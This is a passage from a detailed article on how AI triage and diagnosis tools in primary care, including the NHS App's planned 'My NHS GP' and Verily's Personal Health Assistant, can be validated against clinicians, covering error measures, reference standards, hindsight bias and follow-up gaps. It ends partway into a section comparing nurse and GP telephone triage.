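# Validating AI diagnosis and triage in primary care before it replaces clinicians

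## Triage in primary care and the argument for handing it to AI

Primary care is the part of a health service that people can reach first and without a referral. It includes family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs, in Britain), practice nurses, pharmacists and telephone advice lines. More people ask for help than staff can see at once, so someone has to decide how soon each patient needs care and from whom. This is called triage. Some health services and companies now want artificial intelligence to take the patient's history, suggest what may be wrong and assign the urgency, and a few already let it do part of this. Developers and regulators therefore need a way to test whether such a system is good enough to work without a clinician checking each case.

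Triage assigns a patient an urgency level, such as emergency care now, an urgent GP assessment, a routine appointment or self-care. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, stress that this is not a diagnosis. A nurse on the telephone who cannot tell a heart attack from a strained chest muscle can still be right to send an ambulance, and a clinician may be certain that a patient has asthma without knowing whether today's attack can wait. So a developer that reports only how often its system names the right disease has not shown how well it triages. In pre-screening, many products do both jobs in one conversation. They collect the symptoms and history before any clinician sees the patient, and suggest an urgency level or diagnosis.

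### Who sorts patients now

The person who triages a patient's request is often not a doctor. *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice*, a 2024 case study of British practices, found receptionists, back-office staff, pharmacists, nurses, trainees and established GPs all doing triage, depending on the practice. Requests came in through apps, web forms, automated telephone systems and receptionists reading questions from a flowchart. The rules also varied, and one practice let patients book an in-person appointment only if the triage doctor agreed.

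*Choreographing Triage*, a 2026 study of three National Health Service (NHS) practices, describes two common triage arrangements. Two practices ran "total triage", in which every request, however it arrived, went into a single digital queue and a doctor considered it before anyone decided on an appointment. At the third, receptionists sorted the requests and passed only complex or uncertain cases to a GP.

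Receptionists do more triage than their job title suggests. According to the systematic review *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, booking becomes triage whenever demand exceeds the available appointments, because someone then has to judge who needs one most. The review found specific training for a few problems, such as stroke and domestic violence, and two articles in which GPs still regarded the task as non-clinical. Patients in *English general practice in a period of change*, however, thought receptionists were neither qualified nor trained for triage, and staff also worried about competence and confidence.

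*The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK* (Park, Lee and Wallace, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 18 of them about telephone triage alone, and found that nurses did the triage most often. At NHS 111, England's national advice line, staff and the website follow fixed algorithms called NHS Pathways, with human call handlers and clinicians involved in some cases. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) notes that when information is limited, such systems may as a precaution send patients to a higher level of care than they need.

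Triagers nearly always work with limited information. They have the patient's own account and perhaps the medical record or a photograph, but they can't examine the patient. *Assessing the feasibility of a pre-triage photo and questionnaire protocol* describes how, when a photograph or questionnaire is missing, busy triage doctors often use up a consultation instead of waiting for the patient to reply. Given these limits, it is unsurprising that triagers disagree. In one study of only 25 patients, summarised by Park and colleagues, a nurse working by web chat and a GP recommended the same care in 45% of cases, and the nurse usually chose the more urgent option.

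Alamoudi and colleagues report that the number of online consultation requests from patients in England also grew, from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025.

### Two kinds of system and two kinds of job

The older kind of triage software is the rule-based symptom checker, which follows a tree of questions that its developers wrote in advance. A patient who ticks "chest pain" gets the chest pain branch, and certain combinations of answers lead to "call an ambulance". The same answers always produce the same result, and a reviewer can read the rules. The weakness is that the patient's problem has to fit the prewritten questions. Shaw and colleagues cite accuracy figures for digital symptom checkers from about 48% to 90%, a range too wide for readers to infer much about any particular product.

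Most new systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text. The patient writes in ordinary words, and the model composes each question from the conversation so far. It handles a phrase like "an elephant on my chest" far better than a rule-based checker does. But nobody can list all the paths such a conversation may take, two wordings of the same complaint may lead to different advice, and a change to the model or its written instructions can alter its behaviour across all complaints. Testers therefore have to sample an LLM's behaviour, whereas with a rule-based checker they can also inspect the rules. Many products combine the two, using a learned model to read the patient's text and fixed rules to catch danger signs.

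Whatever its technology, the same software can assist a clinician or replace one, depending on its intended use, which is the developer's formal statement of what the system does, for whom and in what setting. A system assists if, for example, it writes a summary and a GP then decides, whereas use is unsupervised if the system's decision takes effect before any clinician has reviewed it. A test result is evidence only for the use that the test resembled.

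Shaw and colleagues write that final decisions in AI-enabled triage are still subject to human review, and that fully automated triage remains a vision. In practice, the distinction between human-reviewed and automated triage is already blurred. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* describes Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which more than 200 practices and groups of practices use, and which lets patients book an appointment directly after the AI has sorted them. A clinician will eventually see the patient, but triage determines how long the patient waits.

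### The NHS App plan

England is about to try AI triage on a national scale. In July 2026 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, announced a timetable for "My NHS GP", an AI triage tool inside the NHS App, the service's official smartphone app. According to *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool is due to be available to more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to all users of the app by April 2028. It adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care.

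Accounts differ on whether the NHS App triage tool assists clinicians or replaces them. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes the tool assisting them: it wrote a summary, a clinician reviewed it, and the practice then contacted the patient by phone or text. NHS England says the tool "either directs [patients] to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians what they need to prioritise. If the app directs a patient to a pharmacy, it is unclear whether any clinician looks at the case. Directing patients to a service requires very different evidence from helping clinicians prioritise.

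The evidence offered comes from one practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients, where NHS England reports that 29% fewer people queue on the phone and patient satisfaction has held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that this evidence leaves out how many patients used the tool, whether demand simply moved from the telephone to the app, and whether the practice's total workload fell. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, adds that nobody has independently published the 29% figure. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the tool triages patients correctly, because a tool that told every patient to stay at home would also shorten the queue.

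The figures for Smart Triage are similar. Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* reports that the average wait fell from 11 days to 3, calls at peak hours fell by 47% and clinicians were happier, based partly on an independent evaluation. These are real benefits if they hold up, and a shorter wait may itself prevent harm, but the figures do not show how many urgent cases the system missed.

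Money is a major reason for the hurry to adopt AI triage. Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand* quotes Liz Clow, NHS England's director of digital products, saying that "the money isn't there" to meet demand in the old ways. pharmaphorum's *AI-powered triage is coming to the NHS App* mentions a leaked report linking the wider AI programme to lower recruitment targets.

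Professional bodies have been cautious but not hostile. In 2025 the chair of the Royal College of GPs (RCGP) called for rigorous evaluation of any AI that aids diagnosis before patients use it. Patient Safety Learning's summary of press coverage (2026) records worries about privacy and about patients who are less confident with technology. HTN reports that 61% of respondents in research for the UK's National Commission on regulating medical AI thought current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

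In the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), a survey of 8,000 people, 49% of respondents in England said they would be happy to get AI advice for non-urgent problems through the app, and 32% said they would not. When asked to choose, 70% preferred having a human check the AI's output to getting test results as fast as possible.

Shaw and colleagues are evaluating AI triage in the NHS and expect to finish at the end of January 2027, roughly halfway through the first year of the expansion. The evaluation should provide a good deal of evidence about how practices use these tools. But it relies mainly on interviews, workshops and reviews of existing evidence, so it is unlikely to establish how often the tools get the urgency wrong.

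### Measuring how often triage goes wrong

To illustrate the measures, suppose 1,000 patients contact a service, a system assigns each patient one of three urgency levels, and someone later establishes what each patient actually needed.

| True urgency | Assigned emergency | Assigned appointment | Assigned self-care | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency | 36 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| Appointment | 56 | 448 | 56 | 560 |
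| Self-care | 8 | 112 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 100 | 563 | 337 | 1,000 |

The system is right for the 764 patients on the diagonal (36 + 448 + 280), so its overall accuracy is 76.4%. It under-triages the 60 patients to the right of the diagonal (3 + 1 + 56), or 6%, giving them a lower urgency level than they need. It over-triages the 176 to the left (56 + 8 + 112), or 17.6%, giving them a higher level than they need. The denominator of a reported under-triage rate is worth checking. Patients who need only self-care cannot be under-triaged, so some would divide the 60 by the other 600 patients and report 10% from the same table.

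Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches. For emergencies it is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without an emergency whom the system keeps out of emergency care, which is 896 out of 960, or 93.3%. Despite these high rates, only 36 of the 100 people it sent to emergency care needed to go. Emergencies are so rare that the small error rate among the other 960 patients still produced 64 false alarms, more than the number of emergencies it caught.

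Because emergencies are rare, overall accuracy is also a poor guide to safety. The system correctly classifies 36 emergencies and 896 non-emergencies, a total of 932 patients. A system that classified every patient as a non-emergency would be right for 960 patients but would miss every emergency.

The 90% sensitivity is based on only 40 emergencies, of which 36 were caught. The conventional 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with this result, runs from about 77% to 96%, so the true rate of missed emergencies could be anywhere from one in 25 to nearly one in four. With 360 caught out of 400, the estimate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 87% to 93%. With this mix of patients, finding 400 emergencies means following 10,000 people. Serious cases can be even rarer in real services. Park and colleagues summarise a study of 102,822 consultations by young adults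 who had contacted Scotland's telephone line about chest pain. Although chest pain is an alarming symptom, only 3.0% had a serious diagnosis on admission to hospital.

### Three stages of validation

Validation means gathering evidence that a system works for its intended use. It usually has three stages, each slower and more expensive than the one before.

The easiest stage is a test on known cases, which may be vignettes (written descriptions of patients) or old records with known outcomes. A tester can run thousands in an afternoon, include enough rare emergencies for a reliable estimate, and put nobody at risk. But the tester also chooses the case mix, the proportions of different conditions and urgency levels, and overall accuracy depends on that choice. The system in the table gets 90% of emergencies, 80% of appointments and 70% of self-care cases right. On a test set with equal numbers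 of each, the same system's accuracy would be 80% instead of 76.4%.

The next step is to test accuracy in real patients. In silent running, the system processes live requests and researchers record its output, but nobody uses that output in the patients' care. Alternatively, clinicians can see the output but still make the decision. In both cases, patients now describe their own symptoms, well or badly, and emergencies occur at their natural rate. Testing also requires finding out what happened to the people the system would have sent home.

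The last stage is to test whether patients end up better or worse off, by comparing patients who went through the system with similar patients who did not. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a correct urgency level helps no one if there is no appointment to match it. Triage can also increase workload, even when clinicians do it. Park and colleagues describe a randomised trial of telephone triage by GPs and nurses in 42 English practices, with 16,211 patients who had asked for a same-day consultation. Over the next 28 days, GP triage raised the number of contacts with primary care by 33% compared with usual care, and nurse triage raised it by 48%, while the cost per patient was about the same. Eight patients died within a week of their request, and the deaths were unrelated to the trial groups. With so few deaths, even a trial of that size could easily miss a modest change in the death rate.

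Alamoudi and colleagues sorted the 22 studies in a recent review by setting. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The three on primary care relied on vignettes or interviews, so none of the 22 tested AI triage on real patient data in routine general practice. Other studies exist outside the review (the same paper mentions a model for respiratory symptoms in Icelandic clinics), but the imbalance is hard to dismiss. The controlled studies report strong results, typically an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.94. This measure is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen urgent case above a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

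At least one registered study attempts the last stage. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations* tests whether AI triage shortens the delay before British practices complete requests that their staff judge urgent or an emergency. Delay is closer to what patients care about than agreement with a GP is, though it is still not a direct measure of harm.

### The argument for replacement

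The argument for replacing clinicians with AI in triage compares the software with clinicians, so it doesn't require the software to be perfect. It depends on six premises.

1. The right answers are known. For each test case there is a correct urgency level, and the reference standard, the method used to fix that answer, finds it.
2. The system errs no more than clinicians do. The clinicians or existing service whose performance it must match are the comparator.
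3. Its errors cost no more. A system could make fewer mistakes in total and still do more damage, if more of them were missed emergencies.
4. The result carries over from test cases to patients.
5. It holds in every group, including old people, children, and those who speak little English or rarely use a smartphone.
6. It still holds when no clinician checks the output, and as the system changes.

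If all six premises are true, a clinician's review of each case adds cost and delay without making patients safer, and a health service has good reason to drop that review. I think the argument in that form is valid, or nearly so, and the disputes are over its premises.

The second premise depends on the first, because both error rates come from comparison with the same set of answers. It also needs a numerical margin, because no study can show that two error rates are exactly equal. Before they see the results, researchers fix a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall against the comparator that they will accept. If GPs catch 90% of emergencies and the margin is five percentage points, the system passes if its whole confidence interval lies above 85%. This treats the GPs' figure as certain, which it never is. A system that catches 36 of 40 emergencies fails, because the interval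 reaches down to 77%, but one that catches 360 of 400 passes. The system may be equally good in both cases, but only the larger study includes enough emergencies to show that it is within the margin.

The sixth premise is a particular problem for LLMs. A test result applies only to a locked version, one whose model, prompts and settings don't change, but much of the appeal of these products is that they improve. TelcoNews UK reports on an NHS pilot by OneAdvanced, whose language model for directing patients is meant to learn from GPs' corrections. Those corrections may well improve the system, but they also mean that the version in use next year won't be the one that was tested. The system will also have no corrections to learn from if GPs stop checking its output.

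A service can argue for handing a narrow task to AI and leave the rest with clinicians, as the US state of Utah is doing in its pilots of AI prescribing. Every premise of the argument is then easier to test, because the AI has fewer conditions to cover and can fail in fewer ways.

Supporters of replacement also have a strong argument that AI should be compared with the service patients actually get. Clinical Services Journal's *Half of the public avoided contacting their GP about a health concern* reports a December 2025 poll in which 48% of people had delayed or avoided contacting their practice in the previous year. Of those, 30% did not expect to be offered a suitable appointment. Some people already use chatbots instead, according to a poll reported in Digital Health's *One in seven use AI chatbots instead of seeing a doctor*. A system slightly worse than a GP could still do good if it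 reached people who would otherwise have asked nobody. But this comparison requires different evidence. A study would have to count the patients who came forward only because of the AI, and weigh them against those who would have reached a clinician anyway and now get a slightly worse decision.

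## How the right answer to a test case is decided

A triage system's measured error rate is only as reliable as the reference standard, the method used to decide the right answers. An X-ray usually shows whether a wrist is broken, but no comparable test shows how urgent a case is. The systematic review *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* therefore used patient outcomes as a proxy for urgency. It counted patients as urgent if they died in the emergency department or went to intensive care, and as non-urgent if they went home.

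### The possible standards

The easiest standard to apply is a published protocol. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, ran 50 vignettes through publicly available symptom checkers and compared the advice with national guidelines. Anyone can check the right answer by looking it up. But a protocol is itself a way of triaging patients, often a cautious one, and it may be wrong, so the test measures only how closely a system follows it. The result means even less if the developer built the system from the same protocol. Johansson, Ekwall and colleagues (2023), in *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage*, point out that a triage scheme scored against its own cut-offs for vital signs "will in principle never be wrong".

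A single clinician deciding the right answer can weigh details that no protocol anticipates, but a colleague might have answered differently, and the error rate does not reflect this possible disagreement. A vignette usually describes a complaint when it first appears. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) note in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* that more than one urgency level may be defensible at that point, and that it might take a scan or a blood test to choose between them.

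Using a panel of clinicians reduces the influence of any one member's quirks. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies in which panels settled the diagnosis. Nearly half of the panels whose size they could establish had two members, and only 29 of the 81 studies explained what happened when members disagreed. Most panels decided in a meeting, where members can correct each other's mistakes but strong personalities can also sway the group, a risk that *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* mentions. A vote avoids this but treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in an abstract for *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, used simulations to show how forcing panels to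 give yes-or-no verdicts can bias the measured accuracy of the test being evaluated.

Later test results and the final diagnosis are harder to dispute. Judged by this standard, Dutch out-of-hours telephone triage missed 26.5% of strokes and transient ischaemic attacks (brief, stroke-like episodes), according to an Irish evidence review, *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances* (Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024). But a diagnosis alone doesn't establish how urgently a patient needs care. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* contrasts a stabilised cancer patient, who may be gravely ill but not need to be seen quickly, with a child who has a dislocated shoulder and needs urgent care but rarely a hospital bed.

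Triage is meant to improve patients' outcomes, but good care afterwards can hide a triage error. If triage misses anaphylactic shock and an alert nurse treats it in time, the patient survives and, as Johansson and colleagues observe, a study that counts deaths records no failure. The under-triage rate also depends heavily on which outcome a researcher counts as under-triage. Burns and colleagues studied young adults with chest pain whom Scotland's telephone line had directed to less than emergency care. Within a week, 0.02% had died, 2.4% had needed urgent hospital treatment and 6.8% had been admitted to hospital as inpatients.

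Johansson and colleagues asked 18 Swedish triage experts to judge 68 outcomes as possible signs of urgency. The experts accepted 49, including emergency surgery and certain diagnoses. Their clearest rejection was admission to an ordinary ward, probably because many admissions are not urgent. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* combined several signs of urgency for almost 300,000 emergency visits. The combination is more precise than any single sign, but it is still a proxy for urgency.

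### Hindsight

Even a perfectly recorded outcome does not show what level of urgency was reasonable to assign at the time. If one in several thousand people with a certain mild headache turns out to have a bleed in the brain, good triage would not send all of them to hospital, and the person with the bleed received the same sensible advice as the rest.

Knowing how a case ended can change how clinicians judge the care. In *Using case vignettes*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians with some GPs, written cases in which the care was identical and only the ending varied at random. For a patient with abdominal pain, 84% of doctors who read no ending rated the care adequate, compared with 44% of those who read a bad ending and 88% of those who read a good one. Doctors who read the bad ending also put its likelihood at 32%, compared with 15% among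 those who read no ending. The effect appeared in three of the four cases. The exception was a headache case with excellent care, in which nearly everyone considered a bad outcome unlikely.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found something similar among 62 supervisors of trainee GPs. In each vignette the trainee failed to consider an alternative diagnosis. Supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, on a scale where 6 is the pass mark.

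A panel that scores an AI system after reading how each patient fared would probably mark reasonable advice as under-triage when the patient was unlucky, and overlook reckless advice that happened to do no harm.

### Patients nobody followed up

Researchers can use a patient's outcome as the standard only if they find out what it was. Patients sent home are the hardest to trace, and the missed emergencies are among them. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system sent 100 to emergency care and missed four emergencies among the other 900. If researchers learned the diagnoses of only the 100 sent to emergency care, they would find 36 emergencies, all caught by the system, and report a sensitivity of 100% instead of 90%.

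Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, searched the studies covered by earlier systematic reviews for any that avoided this problem. They found none that had investigated everyone the software gave a low priority, or even a random sample of them. Studies of telephone triage by humans have the same gap. In those that Burns and colleagues reviewed, 0.4% to 47% of records, depending on the study, were missing or could not be linked to later care.

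The number of cases counted as under-triaged also depends on the length of follow-up. In one telephone service, the under-triage rate was 8.7% after one day, 10.6% after three and 13.1% after seven. Some of the later cases were presumably real misses that took time to become apparent, but others may have been people who were fine when they called and got worse afterwards. The two can't be told apart from the count alone.

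Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues recommend a "delayed-type" reference standard. Researchers recruit people at home and follow up every episode of illness, including those that never reach a doctor. A panel then decides what the right action would have been. This is expensive because the study must be large. They assume that 0.5% of episodes are acutely life-threatening and that a study needs 310 of these to estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points, so it would have to include 62,000 episodes.

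The delayed panel also reintroduces hindsight. One remedy would be to have its members set an urgency level from what the patient could have reported at the time, before they read what happened. Bertens and colleagues describe a similar procedure for a different purpose. In staged unblinding, the panel gives its verdict before it sees the result of the test under study, and again afterwards.

### Answers that the system itself influenced

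Staged unblinding addresses incorporation bias, in which the output of the system under test helps to determine the "right" answer. Panel members who see that the software recommended self-care may become more likely to choose it themselves, which would inflate the software's measured accuracy. Of the 53 studies in Bertens and colleagues' review that reported on blinding, 21 gave the panel all the available data. When the output contains diagnostic information, such as a scan, hiding it deprives the panel of useful evidence. A triage recommendation adds no facts about the patient, so there is little reason to show it.

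In a real service, the system's output can also contaminate the standard, though less obviously. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale* warns that a doctor who sees "emergency" on the screen may order more tests and admit the patient more readily. If researchers then use admission as the standard, they are judging the system's rating against a decision it influenced. Running the system silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, prevents this.

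### Verily's test of its Personal Health Assistant

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US company Verily, has a more careful reference standard than most and openly reports a poor result. It tested a locked version of the company's Personal Health Assistant (PHA), an app built on a small OpenAI language model. The app questions adults about their symptoms and recommends immediate care, non-urgent follow-up with a clinician, or self-care.

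The team generated 800 synthetic cases from *Telephone Triage Protocols for Nurses*, a standard American handbook. They broke its rules into templates and used a language model to help vary the patients' histories, circumstances and symptoms. Under the handbook's rules, 400 cases were urgent, 300 were non-urgent and 100 were suitable for self-care. Software playing the patient then answered PHA's questions from each written case and disclosed details only when asked. PHA also received a structured medical history.

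The handbook's labels were provisional, and a panel of physicians set the final answer. The team assigned five physicians to each case from a pool of 11, later 13. All had at least eight years of practice after training and worked in emergency or internal medicine. The criteria did not mention family medicine, and GPs might have chosen different urgency levels. Each physician read the written case, the history and the conversation, then chose an urgency level alone, without seeing PHA's recommendation. The panel had an advantage over PHA, which never saw the written case, because the physicians could read about a symptom such as a stiff neck even if PHA failed to ask about it.

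The level with the most votes became the right answer, and ties went to the higher urgency, so a case with two votes for urgent, two for non-urgent and one for self-care counted as urgent. Every case in the analysis had at least three ratings. Removing duplicates and two patients under 18 left 772 cases. The panel found two of these impossible to assess and judged 406 urgent, 305 non-urgent and 59 suitable for self-care. Even if all 28 excluded cases and both unassessable ones had come from the handbook's 100 self-care cases, the panel must have moved at least 11 of the rest to a higher level. A study that used the handbook as its standard would therefore have reported different error rates on the same cases.

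No accepted limits exist for remote triage of adults, so Verily's team set its own in advance, at 5% for urgent under-triage, 15% for non-urgent under-triage and 30% for over-triage. The 5% comes from the American College of Surgeons' committee on trauma, as cited in Burns and colleagues' review. The committee advises under-triage below 5% and over-triage of 25–35%. Verily's team also looked at error rates in related studies, and reasoned that nobody can expect zero misses without examining the patient. They allowed 15% for non-urgent cases because those errors are less immediately dangerous and published rates vary more.

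The surgeons' figures are an awkward fit because they concern injured people. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria*, a study at a Swiss trauma centre, shows how hospitals apply them, by comparing the initial alarm with a score for the injuries that doctors later find. Burns and colleagues recommend the figures for telephone triage mainly because there are few alternatives. The rate of missed emergencies also depends on the denominator. The four missed emergencies in the 1,000-patient example are 10% of all emergencies but only 0.4% of the people whom the system did not send to emergency care. Several of the telephone studies report the second kind of rate, while Verily used the first, which is a far more demanding test.

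To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval had to lie below the limit.

| Error | Errors / cases | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Urgent under-triage | 28 / 406 | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% | 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent under-triage | 56 / 305 | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% | 15% | Failed |
| Over-triage | 40 / 364 | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% | 30% | Passed |

PHA missed 28 urgent cases, sending 27 to non-urgent follow-up and one to self-care. Its over-triage rate was 11% overall, but it gave too high a level to 23 of the 59 self-care cases (39%), compared with 17 of the 305 non-urgent cases (5.6%). Over-triage would therefore be well above 11% in a service whose callers mostly needed self-care.

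To pass, PHA could miss no more than 2.7% of the 406 urgent cases, a much stricter limit than "under 5%" suggests. The 5% limit applies to the upper bound on the miss rate, which is about 4.8% with 11 misses and about 5.1% with 12. A system with a true miss rate of 3% would therefore fail more often than it passed. The team estimated about a 71% chance of meeting all three limits under their planning assumptions. But PHA missed 28 urgent cases when only 11 misses were allowed, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

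The study also shows how much difference blinding may make. For cases that it did not send to immediate care, PHA listed five possible conditions. When physicians wrote their own lists without seeing PHA's, the two lists shared at least one condition 76% of the time. When physicians saw PHA's list and judged whether it contained at least one appropriate condition, the majority said yes in 376 of 377 cases (99.7%). Part of the gap comes from the method, since software matched the written lists by their wording and may have missed synonyms. Still, the 99.7% measures how acceptable the list looked, and Verily's team rightly decline to treat it as independent evidence of accuracy.

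### The cases on which the panel disagreed

PHA's misses were concentrated in cases that divided the physicians. Subtracting the subgroups that the study reports gives this breakdown of the urgent cases:

| Panel's votes | Urgent cases | Missed by PHA | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All five physicians said urgent | 312 | 3 | 1.0% |
| "Urgent" won, but not unanimously | 81 | 19 | 23.5% |
| Tie, resolved upwards to urgent | 13 | 6 | 46.2% |
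| Total | 406 | 28 | 6.9% |

Of the 28 misses, 25 were in the 94 cases that were not unanimous. On the unanimous cases alone, the confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.2% to 2.8%, and PHA would have passed comfortably.

One could conclude that PHA recognises textbook emergencies and fails on hard cases. The tie rule does not explain the failure, because without the 13 ties PHA still missed 22 of 393 urgent cases (5.6%), with an upper bound of 8.4%. Its errors do not look random either. When its answer differed from the panel's on non-urgent cases, it rated the urgency too low 56 times and too high 17 times, which suggests it is not cautious enough. Doubt is also a reason for caution in triage, so if two or three of five physicians think a patient should be seen now, "book an appointment" is a risky answer even if the others would have given it. A triage system is most useful on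 hard cases, since a receptionist can spot many of the obvious ones. If half of all urgent cases were as contentious as these 94, PHA's miss rate would be about 14%.

Alternatively, those cases may have no single right answer, and the study may have counted as errors some recommendations that a competent doctor would also have made. The panel's votes support this. In at least 66 of the urgent cases, all five physicians gave a usable rating and at least one chose a lower level than urgent. Across the 378 urgent cases with five usable ratings, the average panel member therefore under-triaged at least 3.5% by the panel's own standard, and would also have failed the test, which allowed at most 2.7%. Patwardhan and colleagues report that rates for individual reviewers ranged from 0% to 16% for urgent under-triage and from 0% to 41% for non-urgent under-triage. If a single physician had set the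 standard, whether PHA passed could have depended on which physician was chosen.

Both explanations are probably true of some of the 94 cases, but the votes alone can't show which applies to which case. A second round in which the physicians explain their choices would help. PHA's answer was wrong if the dissenters had overlooked a detail and changed their minds on seeing it, but if they kept their view, either level was arguably acceptable. Researchers could also decide in advance that any level chosen by at least two of the five physicians is acceptable, and set a much stricter limit for the unanimous cases. Setting these rules after seeing the results would let them pick a standard that PHA meets. As things stand, PHA failed the test that its developer chose, and that ought to count against unsupervised use.

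The physicians were unanimous on 77% of the urgent cases, but on only 30% of the non-urgent cases and 5 of the 59 self-care cases. Missing ratings may explain a few of the cases without unanimity. Even so, doctors seem to agree fairly well on who needs help now and hardly at all on who can safely stay at home. The first premise of the argument for replacement is therefore weakest for decisions about who can stay at home, which account for much of the labour that automated triage is supposed to save.

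### What the SCARF framework asks for

Researchers have tested symptom checkers for a decade with such varied methods that the results are hard to compare. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, propose a common procedure and checklist, the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). They advise researchers to define the use and the population first, then draw cases from real patients in realistic proportions. Two panels of physicians should each agree on the right answers through discussion, then resolve any differences between the panels the same way. This advice draws on El-Osta and colleagues' *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, in which three independent GPs reinterpreted 139 vignettes that already had set answers.

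At least two people should enter every case into the software, following the same instructions and choosing "not sure" when the case doesn't contain the information. Researchers then report how closely their results agreed, the overall accuracy, the accuracy at each urgency level, how often the advice was safe and how much the errors leaned towards over-triage. A system that does well should go on to a study with users and then to a clinical trial.

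Verily's study follows SCARF in using three urgency levels, reporting the direction of errors and describing its panel fully. It departs from SCARF by using invented cases, with urgent ones deliberately over-represented, and by having the panel vote instead of discuss the cases. Voting has the clear advantage of preserving a record of dissent. If the panel had reached consensus through discussion, nobody could have seen that 25 of the 28 misses were in disputed cases.

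Two of SCARF's recommendations are poorly suited to a test of safety. Kopka and Feufel advise dropping cases on which systems that are good overall do no better than weak ones. This separates good systems from weak ones more clearly, but it could remove the ambiguous patients on whom a panel disagrees. They also suggest a minimum of 45 cases when a sample size calculation is not feasible. The best-known set of that size has 15 emergencies, and a system that caught all 15 could still be missing up to 22% of emergencies, based on a 95% confidence interval. Even with no misses, a study needs at least 72 emergencies to meet Verily's 5% limit.

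Kopka and Feufel leave open whether a "correct" answer should be the main measure. They suggest it may be more useful to ask whether the advice was safe and appropriate for that person, and whether it adds to the demand for care. For the 27 urgent cases that PHA sent to non-urgent follow-up, that would mean finding out whether the delay did any harm, which can't be checked because invented patients have no later course of illness.

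## Being as good as the clinician it would replace

Verily judged its assistant against fixed limits that its team had chosen. The argument for replacement is instead that the system errs no more than the people who do the job now. Testing that requires knowing those people's error rate on similar patients, which depends heavily on who does the job. A call handler following a script, a triage nurse and a GP with the patient's record open make different mistakes.

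### Two decisions on the same calls

England's NHS 111 telephone line allows an unusually direct comparison, because it triages about half of its callers twice. A call handler with no clinical training first works through the NHS Pathways script. A clinician, usually a nurse using different software, then calls the patient back and triages them again. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked 98,946 of these calls to hospital records for the following 24 hours. The calls came from three services in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020.

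Emergency department staff later rated 3,003 of these patients as needing immediate or very urgent care. The clinicians on the telephone had given 493 of them (16.4%) a level less urgent than care within six hours, while the call handlers had done so for only 159 (5.3%). The call handlers missed fewer because their script was much less selective. Of the patients they said needed care within two hours, 21% went to an emergency department, compared with 46% of those whom clinicians put at that level. An AI that missed 10% of these very urgent patients would therefore miss fewer than the clinicians did but more than the call handlers did using the script.

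Both figures are imperfect measures of the error rate. Callers whom the script sent straight to self-care never reached a clinician, so the data exclude most of the script's worst misses. Sexton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 11% of callers advised to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and 88% of those had urgent needs. The clinicians' figure may overstate their errors, since some patients will have got worse after the call. Of the patients admitted to hospital after a clinician had rated them low urgency, 63% went home within a day.

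Whether a system is as good as a nurse also depends on which nurse. Sexton and colleagues found large differences among the 253 clinicians, even after adjusting for the patient's age, sex, symptom and deprivation, the service, and the time of the call. The odds of giving a low urgency level to a patient who was then admitted varied about sixteenfold across the middle 95% of clinicians. A system that matched the average would be better than some of these clinicians and worse than others.

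### Nurses, GPs and other doctors

Denmark has run two kinds of out-of-hours telephone service side by side. In one region, GPs answer the calls without decision software. In the capital, nurses who must use decision software take most calls, and doctors from various specialties take the rest. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, randomly selected 1,294 recorded calls from the two services and gave each to one of 24 physicians to assess. Beeps in the recordings masked the triager's profession.

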